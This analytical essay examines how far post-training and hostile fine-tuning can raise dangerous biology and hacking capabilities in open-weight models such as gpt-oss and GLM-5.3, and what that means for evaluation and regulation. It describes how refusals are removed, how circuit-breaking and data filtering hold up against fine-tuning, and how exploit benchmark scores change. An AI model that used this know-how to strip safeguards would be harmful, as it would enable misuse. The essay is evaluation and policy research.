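METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. It asked OpenAI to train on biology data more like ProtocolQA and to fix a version of that test that overstated performance. It also asked how many failures were refusals, and OpenAI published results for a version of the model with only the refusals removed. Readers needed those results to tell that most of the increase on Gryphon Free Response came from ability the model already had.

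OpenAI counted nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted. METR counted eight, including five of the six urgent ones. METR considered the sixth only partly addressed, which probably explains the difference. METR had asked for clear criteria for the High level, including which expert scores a model would have to beat, and for the reasons behind them. OpenAI replied that it makes these decisions through a holistic process. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not reveal the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them.

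This is a serious criticism because the biology scores conflict. The altered model got more than three times the experts' score on one test and about half their score on another. Whether that counts as High depends on how much weight each test gets. OpenAI may well have judged correctly, but outsiders can't check this most important step without seeing the thresholds. OpenAI could publish them before testing its next model, as METR suggests, without revealing anything about how to train a dangerous model.

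The review also had limits. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had the right to approve the text. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to an earlier draft of the paper, but says its conclusions didn't change. METR could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and it wasn't asked whether OpenAI should release the weights.

METR also wasn't asked about people with larger budgets than the imagined attacker's. It gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for legitimate reasons and publishes the result, which others then develop further. The attacker would benefit from the start-up's work just by downloading the model. A year later, Z.ai showed how much a well-resourced team could add to a model in the same family.

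### From GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August. Both use the same base, and eWeek reports that the extra post-training consisted of more reinforcement learning and synthetic training environments. Comparing the two is unusually useful for seeing what post-training contributed, because new versions of a model often have a new base as well.

The table below uses Z.ai's published scores from *GLM-5.3*. The last column shows the factor by which the odds of success increased. This factor is only a rough guide for ExploitBench, which gives credit for partial progress.

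| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Rise in points | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 (command-line work) | 4.6 | 28.3 | 23.7 | 8.2 |
| ExploitGym, six hours (exploiting flaws) | 4.5 | 15.0 | 10.5 | 3.7 |
| ExploitBench (exploiting browser flaws) | 24.4 | 54.4 | 30.0 | 3.7 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 46.2 | 66.9 | 20.7 | 2.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 81.0 | 88.2 | 7.2 | 1.8 |
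| CyberGym (finding flaws) | 77.2 | 84.5 | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 54.7 | 62.5 | 7.8 | 1.4 |

The CyberGym score rose only a little, partly because GLM-5.2 already solved more than three-quarters of the test. But the odds of success also improved less than on the two exploitation tests. Z.ai likewise reports the largest gains in the later stages of an attack. The odds improved least on Humanity's Last Exam, which depends heavily on knowledge. The extra training seems to have improved the model's ability to do long pieces of work more than its knowledge, although seven tests are too few to be sure.

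How much a model appears to gain from further training can depend heavily on the choice of test. Both versions of Terminal-Bench test command-line work, but the gain is 7.2 points on the older version and 23.7 on the newer one. An evaluator who used only the older version might have concluded that more post-training would add little.

### Do outside tests confirm the jump?

Z.ai ran most of these tests itself and may have used different scaffolds for the two models. The best check comes from the Japan AI Safety Institute, which ran both models on ExploitBench. Its first attempt gave the opposite result, with GLM-5.3 scoring 0.61 out of 16 and GLM-5.2 scoring 2.80, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

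The institute read the logs and found that GLM-5.3 never called the grading tool on 32 of the 41 tasks, so any working exploit it wrote on those tasks earned nothing. The logs contained the model's reasoning for only 6.4% of its turns. The institute then changed three scaffold settings together. The scaffold now explicitly turned on reasoning, kept the reasoning it received, and sent it back to the model on later turns. GLM-5.3 rose to 8.34 and GLM-5.2 to 3.37. The institute doesn't know which of the three settings mattered most.

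A faulty set-up had therefore hidden the whole effect of two months' training. It handicapped one model far more than the other, even though both ran under the same conditions. A modification gap is the difference between two measurements, so an evaluator has to check the set-up as carefully for the altered model as for the original.

As percentages of the maximum, the main results are:

| Evaluator | Attempts per task | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
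|---|---|---|---|
| Japan AI Safety Institute, first set-up | one | 17.5% | 3.8% |
| Japan AI Safety Institute, corrected set-up | one | 21.0% | 52.1% |
| Z.ai's table | three pooled for GLM-5.3, not stated for GLM-5.2 | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| CAISI, September 2026 | best of three | – | about 61% |

In the institute's corrected results, the gain is 31 points, almost the same as Z.ai's figure of 30. GLM-5.3 reached the top tier, control over what the program does next, on 8 of the 41 flaws, compared with none for GLM-5.2 and one for Opus 4.8. It reached at least the middle tier on 31 flaws, compared with 5 for GLM-5.2.

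CAISI's figure for GLM-5.3 is higher than Z.ai's, so the developer doesn't seem to have exaggerated. Fasano and colleagues report that CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% in July, but the 40-point difference between that score and GLM-5.3's may overstate the gain, because the July result may not have used the best of three attempts.

The coding gains also have some outside support. KrASIA reports that GLM-5.3 ranked second and GLM-5.2 fifth on FrontierSWE, a test of difficult software projects. According to Z.ai's release page, an outside company, Proximal, ran the test.

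The flaws in ExploitBench are public, so the Japanese institute can't tell whether GLM-5.3 worked out its exploits or learned them from published ones. Both models had the same pretraining, so exploits memorised at that stage are less likely to explain the difference in their results. But Z.ai could have included similar material in the later training, deliberately or by accident. The institute also ran the browser's JavaScript engine on its own, without the other defences of a real browser, so the 8 successful exploits wouldn't necessarily let an attacker take over a computer.

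### What the jump says about the ceiling of published weights

GLM-5.2's off-the-shelf score on ExploitBench in June was a poor guide to how well its base model could perform with more training. With Z.ai's resources, it could be trained to score at least 54.4, and another round of training may raise that again. The same could be true of other open-weight models that developers release partway through a long post-training programme. Outsiders would gain less from further training a model that its developer had already trained close to its limit.

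An outsider might not have been able to turn GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3. Z.ai had its own training environments, data from earlier runs, and engineers who had already trained the same base model. It may also have restarted from an earlier copy of the weights, which is easier than correcting a finished model. Just running a model with 753 billion parameters takes a powerful server, and reinforcement learning requires running it repeatedly on long tasks. Z.ai's release page doesn't give the training cost, so we can't tell from it what budget a 30-point gain requires.

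A large technology company or a government could probably afford this training, but small groups probably couldn't. The skill needed may fall, though, as AI agents take over more of the engineering. In Z.ai's own table, GLM-5.3 scored 39.8 on PostTrainBench, which tests how well agents can post-train other models.

For most people, these obstacles stopped mattering when Z.ai published the GLM-5.3 weights. Anyone with the computers to run the new model can now download it, get the higher score, and train it further. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai acknowledged it would have no control over how people modified the model after release.

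In the gpt-oss study, Wallace and colleagues gave their model narrow training in hacking, but found that most of its failures came from weak general skills as an agent. Z.ai concentrated on coding and long tasks when training GLM-5.3, and reports that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". Broad training may therefore improve hacking more than training on security puzzles does. If so, malicious fine-tuning on puzzles alone will underestimate what training on the scale a developer could manage would add.

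More broad training might have added little to gpt-oss because it had already been trained broadly, but GLM-5.2 was presumably well trained too. One model is also about six times the size of the other, and training methods improved in the year between the two efforts. Two cases aren't enough to tell which of these differences mattered. It would help to give gpt-oss more general agent training and measure the effect on hacking.

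### When fine-tuning adds little

Deep Ignorance, by contrast, tested whether a model would stay ignorant of a subject that had been left out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, varying only how the data was filtered. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of the size of GLM-5.3.

The filter first searched the pretraining documents for terms associated with biological threats. About 92% of the documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged. The strongest version of the filter removed the rest. In a milder version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents in the last stage of training and kept those that seemed harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

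The filtered models did poorly on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology that is harmless in itself but related to biological threats. They also resisted further training on text about the subject, for up to 300 million tokens and 10,000 steps. They lasted more than ten times as long as models with the best protections added after pretraining.

One of those protections was circuit-breaking, the kind of training that Hofstätter and colleagues used to strengthen a password lock. Before any hostile training, circuit-breaking worked about as well as filtering, so evaluators who tested only the released weights would have seen little reason to prefer one over the other. But the circuit-broken model had learned the biology during pretraining and still had most of it in its weights, so a short course of fine-tuning only had to undo the later suppression. Teaching the subject to the filtered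 model takes far more text.

Two models with equal off-the-shelf scores can have very different modification gaps. A low score can mean that a model refuses, that its developer has suppressed the knowledge, or that the knowledge isn't there, and these take increasing amounts of training to overcome. The small training runs that separate revealed skills from taught ones can help distinguish the last two, because they tend to restore suppressed knowledge quickly and teach missing knowledge slowly.

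OpenAI had also limited biology in gpt-oss's pretraining, with much less effect. It filtered out some hazardous text and roughly halved the amount of data from several biology datasets. In OpenAI's tests, with refusals removed from both models, gpt-oss still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. The remaining half of the data presumably still contained most of the facts, so a developer who wants to keep a subject out of a model would have to remove nearly all the text about it.

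Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information from the prompt or a search tool. Adding circuit-breaking helped against this, but no combination that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood fine-tuning followed by a search for the missing facts. A filtered model may therefore have a small modification gap when it relies only on what it learned in training, and a much larger one when it can use outside sources.

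The hostile training also used only 300 million tokens, about one part in 1,800 of the number used in pretraining. By the estimate above, that takes less than a day on one chip. The attacker in OpenAI's study could pay for far more, although finding enough relevant text might be difficult. Larger models may also be better at working out missing facts from related ones.

It is harder to see how filtering could have prevented the rise in GLM-5.3's hacking ability, which grew out of training in ordinary coding. A developer can't remove ordinary coding from the data and still sell a coding model. Filtering seems best suited to specialist knowledge that most users never need.

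### Plotting the score against the training effort

A single modified score can't show these differences, because it depends on where the evaluator stopped. It is better to test the model at intervals during the training and plot the results. The following numbers are invented, for two models that both score 30% on a four-option test where guessing would earn 25%:

| Training tokens | Model with suppressed knowledge | Model that never learned the subject |
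|---|---|---|
| none | 30% | 30% |
| 1 million | 55% | 30% |
| 30 million | 60% | 33% |
| 300 million | 61% | 38% |

After training on a million tokens, the modification gap is 25 points for the first model and zero for the second. After 300 million tokens, it is 31 points and 8 points. The second model's score is still rising at the end, so its final score does not establish what a billion tokens would do. The first model's score has levelled off, and more of the same data probably won't help much.

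OpenAI published a curve of this kind for Gryphon Free Response. It shows gpt-oss's score starting near zero because of refusals, then passing the expert level during training.

*TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) presents software that tests a model every 100 steps during hostile fine-tuning. They point out that a model that withstands 400 steps is much harder to misuse than one that fails after 50, even if both end up in the same state. Testing only before and after training would not show this difference.

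They then reduce each curve to one number. At each step t they calculate

safety(t) × capability(t)

where safety is the share of WMDP-Bio questions the model gets wrong and capability is its average score on three general tests. They add this up over the whole run to get a measure of resistance. Multiplying the two stops a developer from earning a good score by breaking the model. One of the eleven models, a version of Llama 3 with a defence called TAR, averaged 0.917 for safety but only 0.144 for capability. Both figures are worse than random guessing on four-option questions would give, so the model had mostly stopped producing usable answers. It came last.

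However, reducing the curve to a single number loses much of the information that made it useful. Suppose one model's score on dangerous questions stays at 30% for the first half of the training and then jumps to 60%, while another's rises steadily from 30% to 60%. Both average 45%, but a quarter of the way through, the first is still at 30% and the second has reached 37.5%. That early difference is what matters to someone with a small budget. Models with better general ability also score higher on this measure, even if their protections are equally strong.

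Small differences in the ranking mean little. A Llama 3 model with a defence called latent adversarial training scored 0.321, and an undefended Llama 3.1 model scored 0.316. Because the models are different versions and each test had only 100 questions, this gap is weak evidence that the defence works, though Dahlgren and Muhamed treat it as such. With so few questions, some of the temporary recoveries they saw during training could also be noise. Their 500-step runs are long enough to catch most protections failing, but are much shorter than the 10,000-step runs that O'Brien and colleagues used.

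A useful chart for an open-weight release would have dollars or chip-hours on a logarithmic horizontal axis, so that a weekend project and a company's effort both fit. Each kind of training would need its own line, because the cheapest method at one budget may be useless at another. For gpt-oss in biology, removing refusals would produce a steep rise at the left-hand edge, and further training a gradual one after it. For GLM-5.2 in hacking, Z.ai's result would be one high point far to the right, though Z.ai hasn't disclosed the cost. Filling in the rest of that line would require new training runs by outsiders.

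## What the off-the-shelf baseline can and cannot decide

For most open-weight models, the off-the-shelf score D, at the far left of such a chart, is the only point anyone has measured. Companies still have to use it to choose which model to run, governments to choose what to warn about, and developers to choose whether to publish weights at all. D is enough for some of these decisions and badly misleading for others, depending mostly on whose abilities matter.

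### Whose abilities each score describes

| Who | Budget for changes | Score that describes them |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who runs the model as downloaded | none | D |
| Someone who downloads an altered copy | none beyond the download | the best score among the copies available so far |
| A skilled team with a modest budget | perhaps thousands of dollars | E or F at that budget |
| A well-funded organisation | millions of dollars or more | F at that budget |

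The first row covers fewer people than it seems to, because many users of a model as large as GLM-5.3 rent access from a host or run a compressed copy, and either way they may not get exactly D. About a week after release, the Hugging Face page for *GLM-5.3* listed 37 quantised copies, 3 fine-tuned ones and 410,074 downloads in the previous month.

That ratio is a poor estimate of how many people modify the model. One user can download the files many times, a team that retrains the model doesn't have to upload the result, and a week is very little time to train a model that large. The counts do show that altered copies of even a very large model can appear within days.

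Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has better evidence about skilled users. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) examined highly cited papers that mentioned any of eight open model families, from GPT-2 to Llama 3. Of 516 different papers, 242 (47%) used a model in a way that needed its weights. In a second sample of 137 papers that used closed models, researchers did almost nothing except prompt them.

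The 47% includes researchers who examined a model's internals or timed it on different chips, which doesn't change the weights, so it isn't a modification rate. But many of the other papers mentioned a model without using it, so the equivalent share among researchers who used one must be higher than 47%. The sample is also limited to published research from 2019 to 2024, mostly on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, which can run on one chip or a small cluster. GLM-5.3 is more than ten times the size of the largest of those, so I expect far fewer academics to retrain it.

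How much the rate of modification matters depends on the decision. A company that wants to know what its staff will get from a model can ignore the rare user who retrains it. For misuse, that user may matter most, since a single upload makes the modified model available to everyone else. Casper and colleagues give a precedent from image generation, where modified open-weight models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Testing the original image models as released would have been a poor guide to that harm.

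### What speaks for the baseline

An evaluator can measure D for two models under the same conditions, but F depends on who did the training and how well. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss and only prompted the rival models, so its results can't rank the models by their abilities after modification. Comparisons of D can also be unfair, because identical settings can handicap one model more than another, as the Japan AI Safety Institute found with GLM-5.3. The institute could find and correct that fault by reading the logs. If training fails to improve a model, it is harder to tell whether the model or the training was at fault.

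D should also be reproducible, because the weights don't change. Miller and colleagues point out that when a company retires an old closed model, nobody can replicate the findings based on it. But reproducing a score takes more than having the same weights. CAISI wrote in its request for comments on benchmark practice that consistent practices for reproducible evaluation "are only beginning to emerge", and GLM-5.2's two official scores on ExploitBench illustrate this. Evaluators therefore have to publish their settings for D to be reproducible.

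The off-the-shelf baseline is also cheaper to measure. Malicious fine-tuning on the scale OpenAI imagined could cost millions of dollars, which a small laboratory can't spend on every release, so there is good reason not to require it for every model. But removing refusals costs far less, so expense is a poor reason to stop at D when a laboratory can afford to test a refusal-free copy.

The best argument for the baseline is that it gives a floor. Suppose officials have decided to act once a model can do some dangerous task at least half the time. If D is already 55%, they need no further tests, because E and F can't be lower. If D is 30%, they don't yet know whether to act. They need an estimate m of how far modification could raise the score, and can treat the model as below the threshold only if

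D + m < 50%

For gpt-oss, the right safety margin m would have been a few points on hacking puzzles and more than 70 points on one of the biology tests. A single margin for all subjects would therefore be far too large for some or far too small for others. Even a rule based on D depends on someone measuring F, because evaluators can only set m sensibly by modifying at least a few models and testing them again.

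The floor also applies only to the test. If a model scored 55% because it had memorized half the answers, officials who acted on that score would be responding to an ability that might not exist outside the benchmark. The floor is also limited to people who can run the model as the evaluator did.

### Added risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that the relevant quantity is marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what already exists. An open-weight model may give clear instructions for something harmful, but that adds little if a search engine gives the same instructions. In their framework, an analyst first identifies the threat, then works out how large the risk and how good the defences would be without open models. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models increase the risk, considers how easily society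 could defend against the increase, and states the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied this framework to existing studies of misuse and found that most hadn't established how much risk open models added.

Evaluators usually score a new model and the best existing one off the shelf, and treat the difference as the danger the new model adds. This works if further training would raise both scores by about the same amount. Otherwise, the difference can have the wrong sign. Suppose an existing model scores 30 off the shelf and 55 after someone modifies it, while a new model that often refuses goes from 10 to 60. The new model looks 20 points less dangerous off the shelf, but it is 5 points more dangerous in the hands of anyone willing to modify either model or download a modified copy.

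Something close to this happened with gpt-oss-120b on Gryphon Free Response, where refusals alone made the released model look harmless. The easiest fix is to remove the refusals from both models before comparing them. This eliminates the largest distortion, but it doesn't measure what a model would learn from further training.

Choosing the reference model is a separate difficulty. If each of ten releases adds 3 points to the best score available, no single developer has added much, but the best public score has risen by 30 points. Comparing the tenth release with the best model available before the first would show the full increase, but it would also attribute to the tenth developer abilities that nine others had already made public. Stopping the tenth release would prevent only the last 3 points. I think evaluators should report both differences, because the 3-point difference is relevant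 to whether one company should publish its weights, and the 30-point difference is relevant to how much society needs to spend on defences.

Estimating marginal risk also requires a comparison with closed models, but UK AISI and CAISI tested those without the filters that the public faces. Someone with malicious intentions might therefore get more help from a weaker open model, such as Kimi K3, than from a stronger closed one, and the gap in scores doesn't show how much more.

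### What speaks against relying on it

Three objections are common: nobody can reverse a release, determined people will modify the weights, and the tools used with the models will improve. All three are true, but they have different consequences.

Developers can't withdraw open weights after publishing them, which makes a mistaken release more serious. This is a reason to measure more before release, since a developer who waits a month can still publish. The argument is somewhat weaker when a more capable open model will soon be available. GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June 2026 as the most capable open-weight model for hacking, and the stronger Kimi K3 was due by 27 July, about six weeks later. Someone who wanted better hacking ability at the end of July could get it by downloading a different model, with no retraining. For a model of middling capability, then, the next release may matter more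 than anything outsiders do to the current one. This doesn't apply to the first open model to cross a dangerous threshold, because no equivalent is already available.

The second objection is strong because modified models are easy to share. Most users aren't experts, and the figures from Hugging Face and CSET are compatible with only a small share of users ever training anything, but the rest can use copies that someone else has modified. Moonshot put Kimi K3 under a custom licence, as TechInformed reports, and Z.ai chose the permissive MIT licence for GLM-5.3. A licence can restrict what law-abiding companies do with a modified copy, but it won't deter a criminal.

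Several people have argued that developers should do the modifying first. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, a post by a former OpenAI employee, is about versions trained specifically for a dangerous task, such as designing biological weapons. Companies that don't build and test such versions are underestimating the risks, according to the post, which found that only OpenAI had committed to doing so and that evidence of its follow-through was limited. (OpenAI's work on gpt-oss is an example of what the post asks for.)

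A commenter replied that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist yet on the day of release, since outsiders will later build better scaffolds and fine-tunes. The post's writer agreed, but added that companies sometimes have specialised versions in-house and don't appear to test those either. A developer can't test a scaffold that nobody has written, but it seems right that it should still test what it already has or could easily make.

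It also suggests a way to address the third objection. Because the weights are fixed, an evaluator can rerun an old open-weight model every six months with the best current tools, and any change in score will come from the tools alone. This would show how fast E rises, which people now mostly have to guess. The retests would come too late to influence the original release, but they would help the next developer choose a safety margin and help defenders decide whether to reassess a model they had dismissed a year earlier.

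### AISI's preparation time

AISI uses the lag between closed and open models to estimate how long defenders have to prepare. When a closed model gains a new hacking ability, defenders with access to that model have a few months to find and fix weaknesses before an open-weight model offers the same ability without the same safeguards.

Project Glasswing is an example of how people can use such a window. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to selected organisations in April 2026, and Fasano and colleagues report that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. GLM-5.3's weights came out in late August, more than four months later. That gap gave defenders a head start, as Fasano and colleagues say, but finding a flaw is only the first step towards fixing it. Fasano and colleagues also work for a company that has an interest in the programme looking good.

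To plan for this window, a defender needs to know when attackers will reach a given level by any route, including retraining. That requires F at several budgets, but AISI had something close to D.

CAISI's scale allows a rough estimate of how much difference this could make. The frontier rose by about 55 points a month in general ability, and a gain of 110 points nearly doubles the odds of success on each task. If retraining doubled an open-weight model's odds, it would shorten the preparation time by about two months. The improvement from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench multiplied the odds by about 3.7, which equals about 227 points, or four months of frontier progress. That is as long as AISI's lower estimate of the whole lag. The calculation is crude, because it mixes a hacking test with the pace of general progress and Z.ai itself took two months to make the improvement, but it suggests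 that retraining could shorten the preparation time by months.

This problem doesn't undermine AISI's main conclusion that defenders have a short window and should prepare now. If the lag is really shorter than measured, the case for preparing now is stronger. The estimate would be dangerous if a defender assumed four months remained and put off the work until the third. AISI also warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026, and it cautions against applying its cyber figures to other kinds of capability.

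### Testing Kimi K3 before the weights came out

UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 four days before its weights were due for release on 27 July, so readers had a little notice of what anyone would soon be able to download.

A score close to D was enough to warn defenders, because nothing that happened after the release could make the same weights less capable. Deciding whether to publish the weights would have required F, which nobody outside Moonshot could measure because outsiders did not yet have the weights to train.

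Kimi K3's safeguards hadn't stopped it from attempting the tasks, so removing its refusals would probably have added little to those scores. It was unknown how much the model could learn from further training. With access to the weights under a confidentiality agreement, the institutes could have run at least a small training test before 27 July.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls. Axios reports that only selected security partners had access during that time. Z.ai also disclosed that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them of critical or high severity. It offered to scan the code of open-source projects.

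At the end of the fortnight, Z.ai had to decide whether to publish the weights, so it needed F, the score a capable outsider could reach after changing them. Tse and colleagues ask for that score in the framework Z.ai helped to write. The scores Z.ai published for GLM-5.3 are for the unmodified model, so they give only a floor for F. They showed enough hacking ability to justify a delay, a conclusion that a floor can support.

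Two weeks is long enough to remove the refusals from a copy of the model and test it, or to fine-tune it on a narrow subject. It is probably too short for reinforcement learning on the scale that produced GLM-5.3. METR worked under a similar limit when it reviewed OpenAI's study of gpt-oss. Developers who want to know the most a well-funded team could achieve will have to begin that work months before the planned release.

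Fasano and colleagues' tests showed that the delay did little to make the safeguards robust. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. Z.ai couldn't have enforced a registration rule after publishing the weights. The delay could still give Z.ai's partners time to find and report flaws, which seems to me its main practical value.

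Outside results came later still. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, about three weeks after the weights were released, and Fasano and colleagues followed on 29 September. AsiaOne reported Irregular's results on 29 October, about two months after the release, when it was too late to act on them by keeping the weights private.

A fair decision also has to count the benefits of publishing. Axios reports that when Hugging Face investigated a breach involving OpenAI's models, guardrails kept leading US models from helping, so the company used GLM-5.2 instead. A defender in that position mainly cares about D, because in an emergency a model that works as downloaded is more useful than one that needs a week of training.

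### What official rules and guidance ask for

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing. Publishing the weights doesn't exempt such a model. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025). Under the Code, they should draw out a model's capabilities at least as well as the relevant malicious users realistically could, and fine-tuning is one of the methods listed. Safeguards should also withstand attacks such as hostile fine-tuning, taking into account how the developer plans to distribute the model.

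In the terms used here, the code calls for F at an attacker's budget. It doesn't specify that budget, so a developer could assume a poorly equipped attacker and do very little training. But for a model with public weights, a developer who measured only D would struggle to argue that its tests matched what malicious users can do. Of the official documents discussed here, the code comes closest to requiring tests of modified versions.

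The code also exempts developers from its security commitment for any model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. The reasoning is the same as for marginal risk, since a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one that is freely available. The comparison should ideally use F for both models, because a thief can retrain stolen weights just as a user can retrain public ones.

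People who modify a model mostly fall outside these duties. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who changes a general-purpose model becomes responsible as its provider only if the change used more than about a third of the computing used to train the original. O'Brien and colleagues' hostile fine-tuning used about one token for every 1,800 in pretraining. Anyone who strips a model's safeguards will stay far below the limit, so the rules don't oblige anyone but the original developer to test what the model can do without them.

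US guidance is voluntary. In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI that June, released a second draft of its guidelines on managing misuse risk. The draft advises developers to estimate a model's misuse risk before deploying it, compare that risk with what people can already do by other means, and allow for the possibility that users with the weights will fine-tune away the model's safeguards.

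A newer draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), concerns uplift, the improvement in what people can do when they have a model's help ("SI" is short for super intelligence). NIST opened it for comment on 24 November 2026, with a deadline of 22 February 2027. As a draft of suggested practices, it doesn't require anyone to test a modified model.

An uplift study, like any other test, can measure the model as released or a modified copy. Suppose 30% of participants complete a task without a model and 45% complete it with an open-weight model as released, an uplift of 15 percentage points. If 55% complete it with a copy without refusals, the uplift for anyone who downloads that copy is 25 points. A study of an open-weight model should therefore include a group that uses the refusal-free copy. To estimate marginal risk, it should also let the comparison group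 use existing open-weight models, since people already have access to them.

Tests of the unmodified model are the right ones when a government agency is deciding whether to procure a model that it will run unchanged on a known host. According to NIST, CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the US government, to support evaluation when agencies procure AI. The agency needs to know how well that exact set-up performs tasks such as summarising documents. That performance does not depend on what a hostile team could do with the weights.

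In August 2026 the US government reportedly decided not to safety-test open-weight models, but CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 the following month. These are compatible if the decision covered only tests before release. The government would then measure even D only after the weights were public, and would leave any earlier test of a modified version to the developer.
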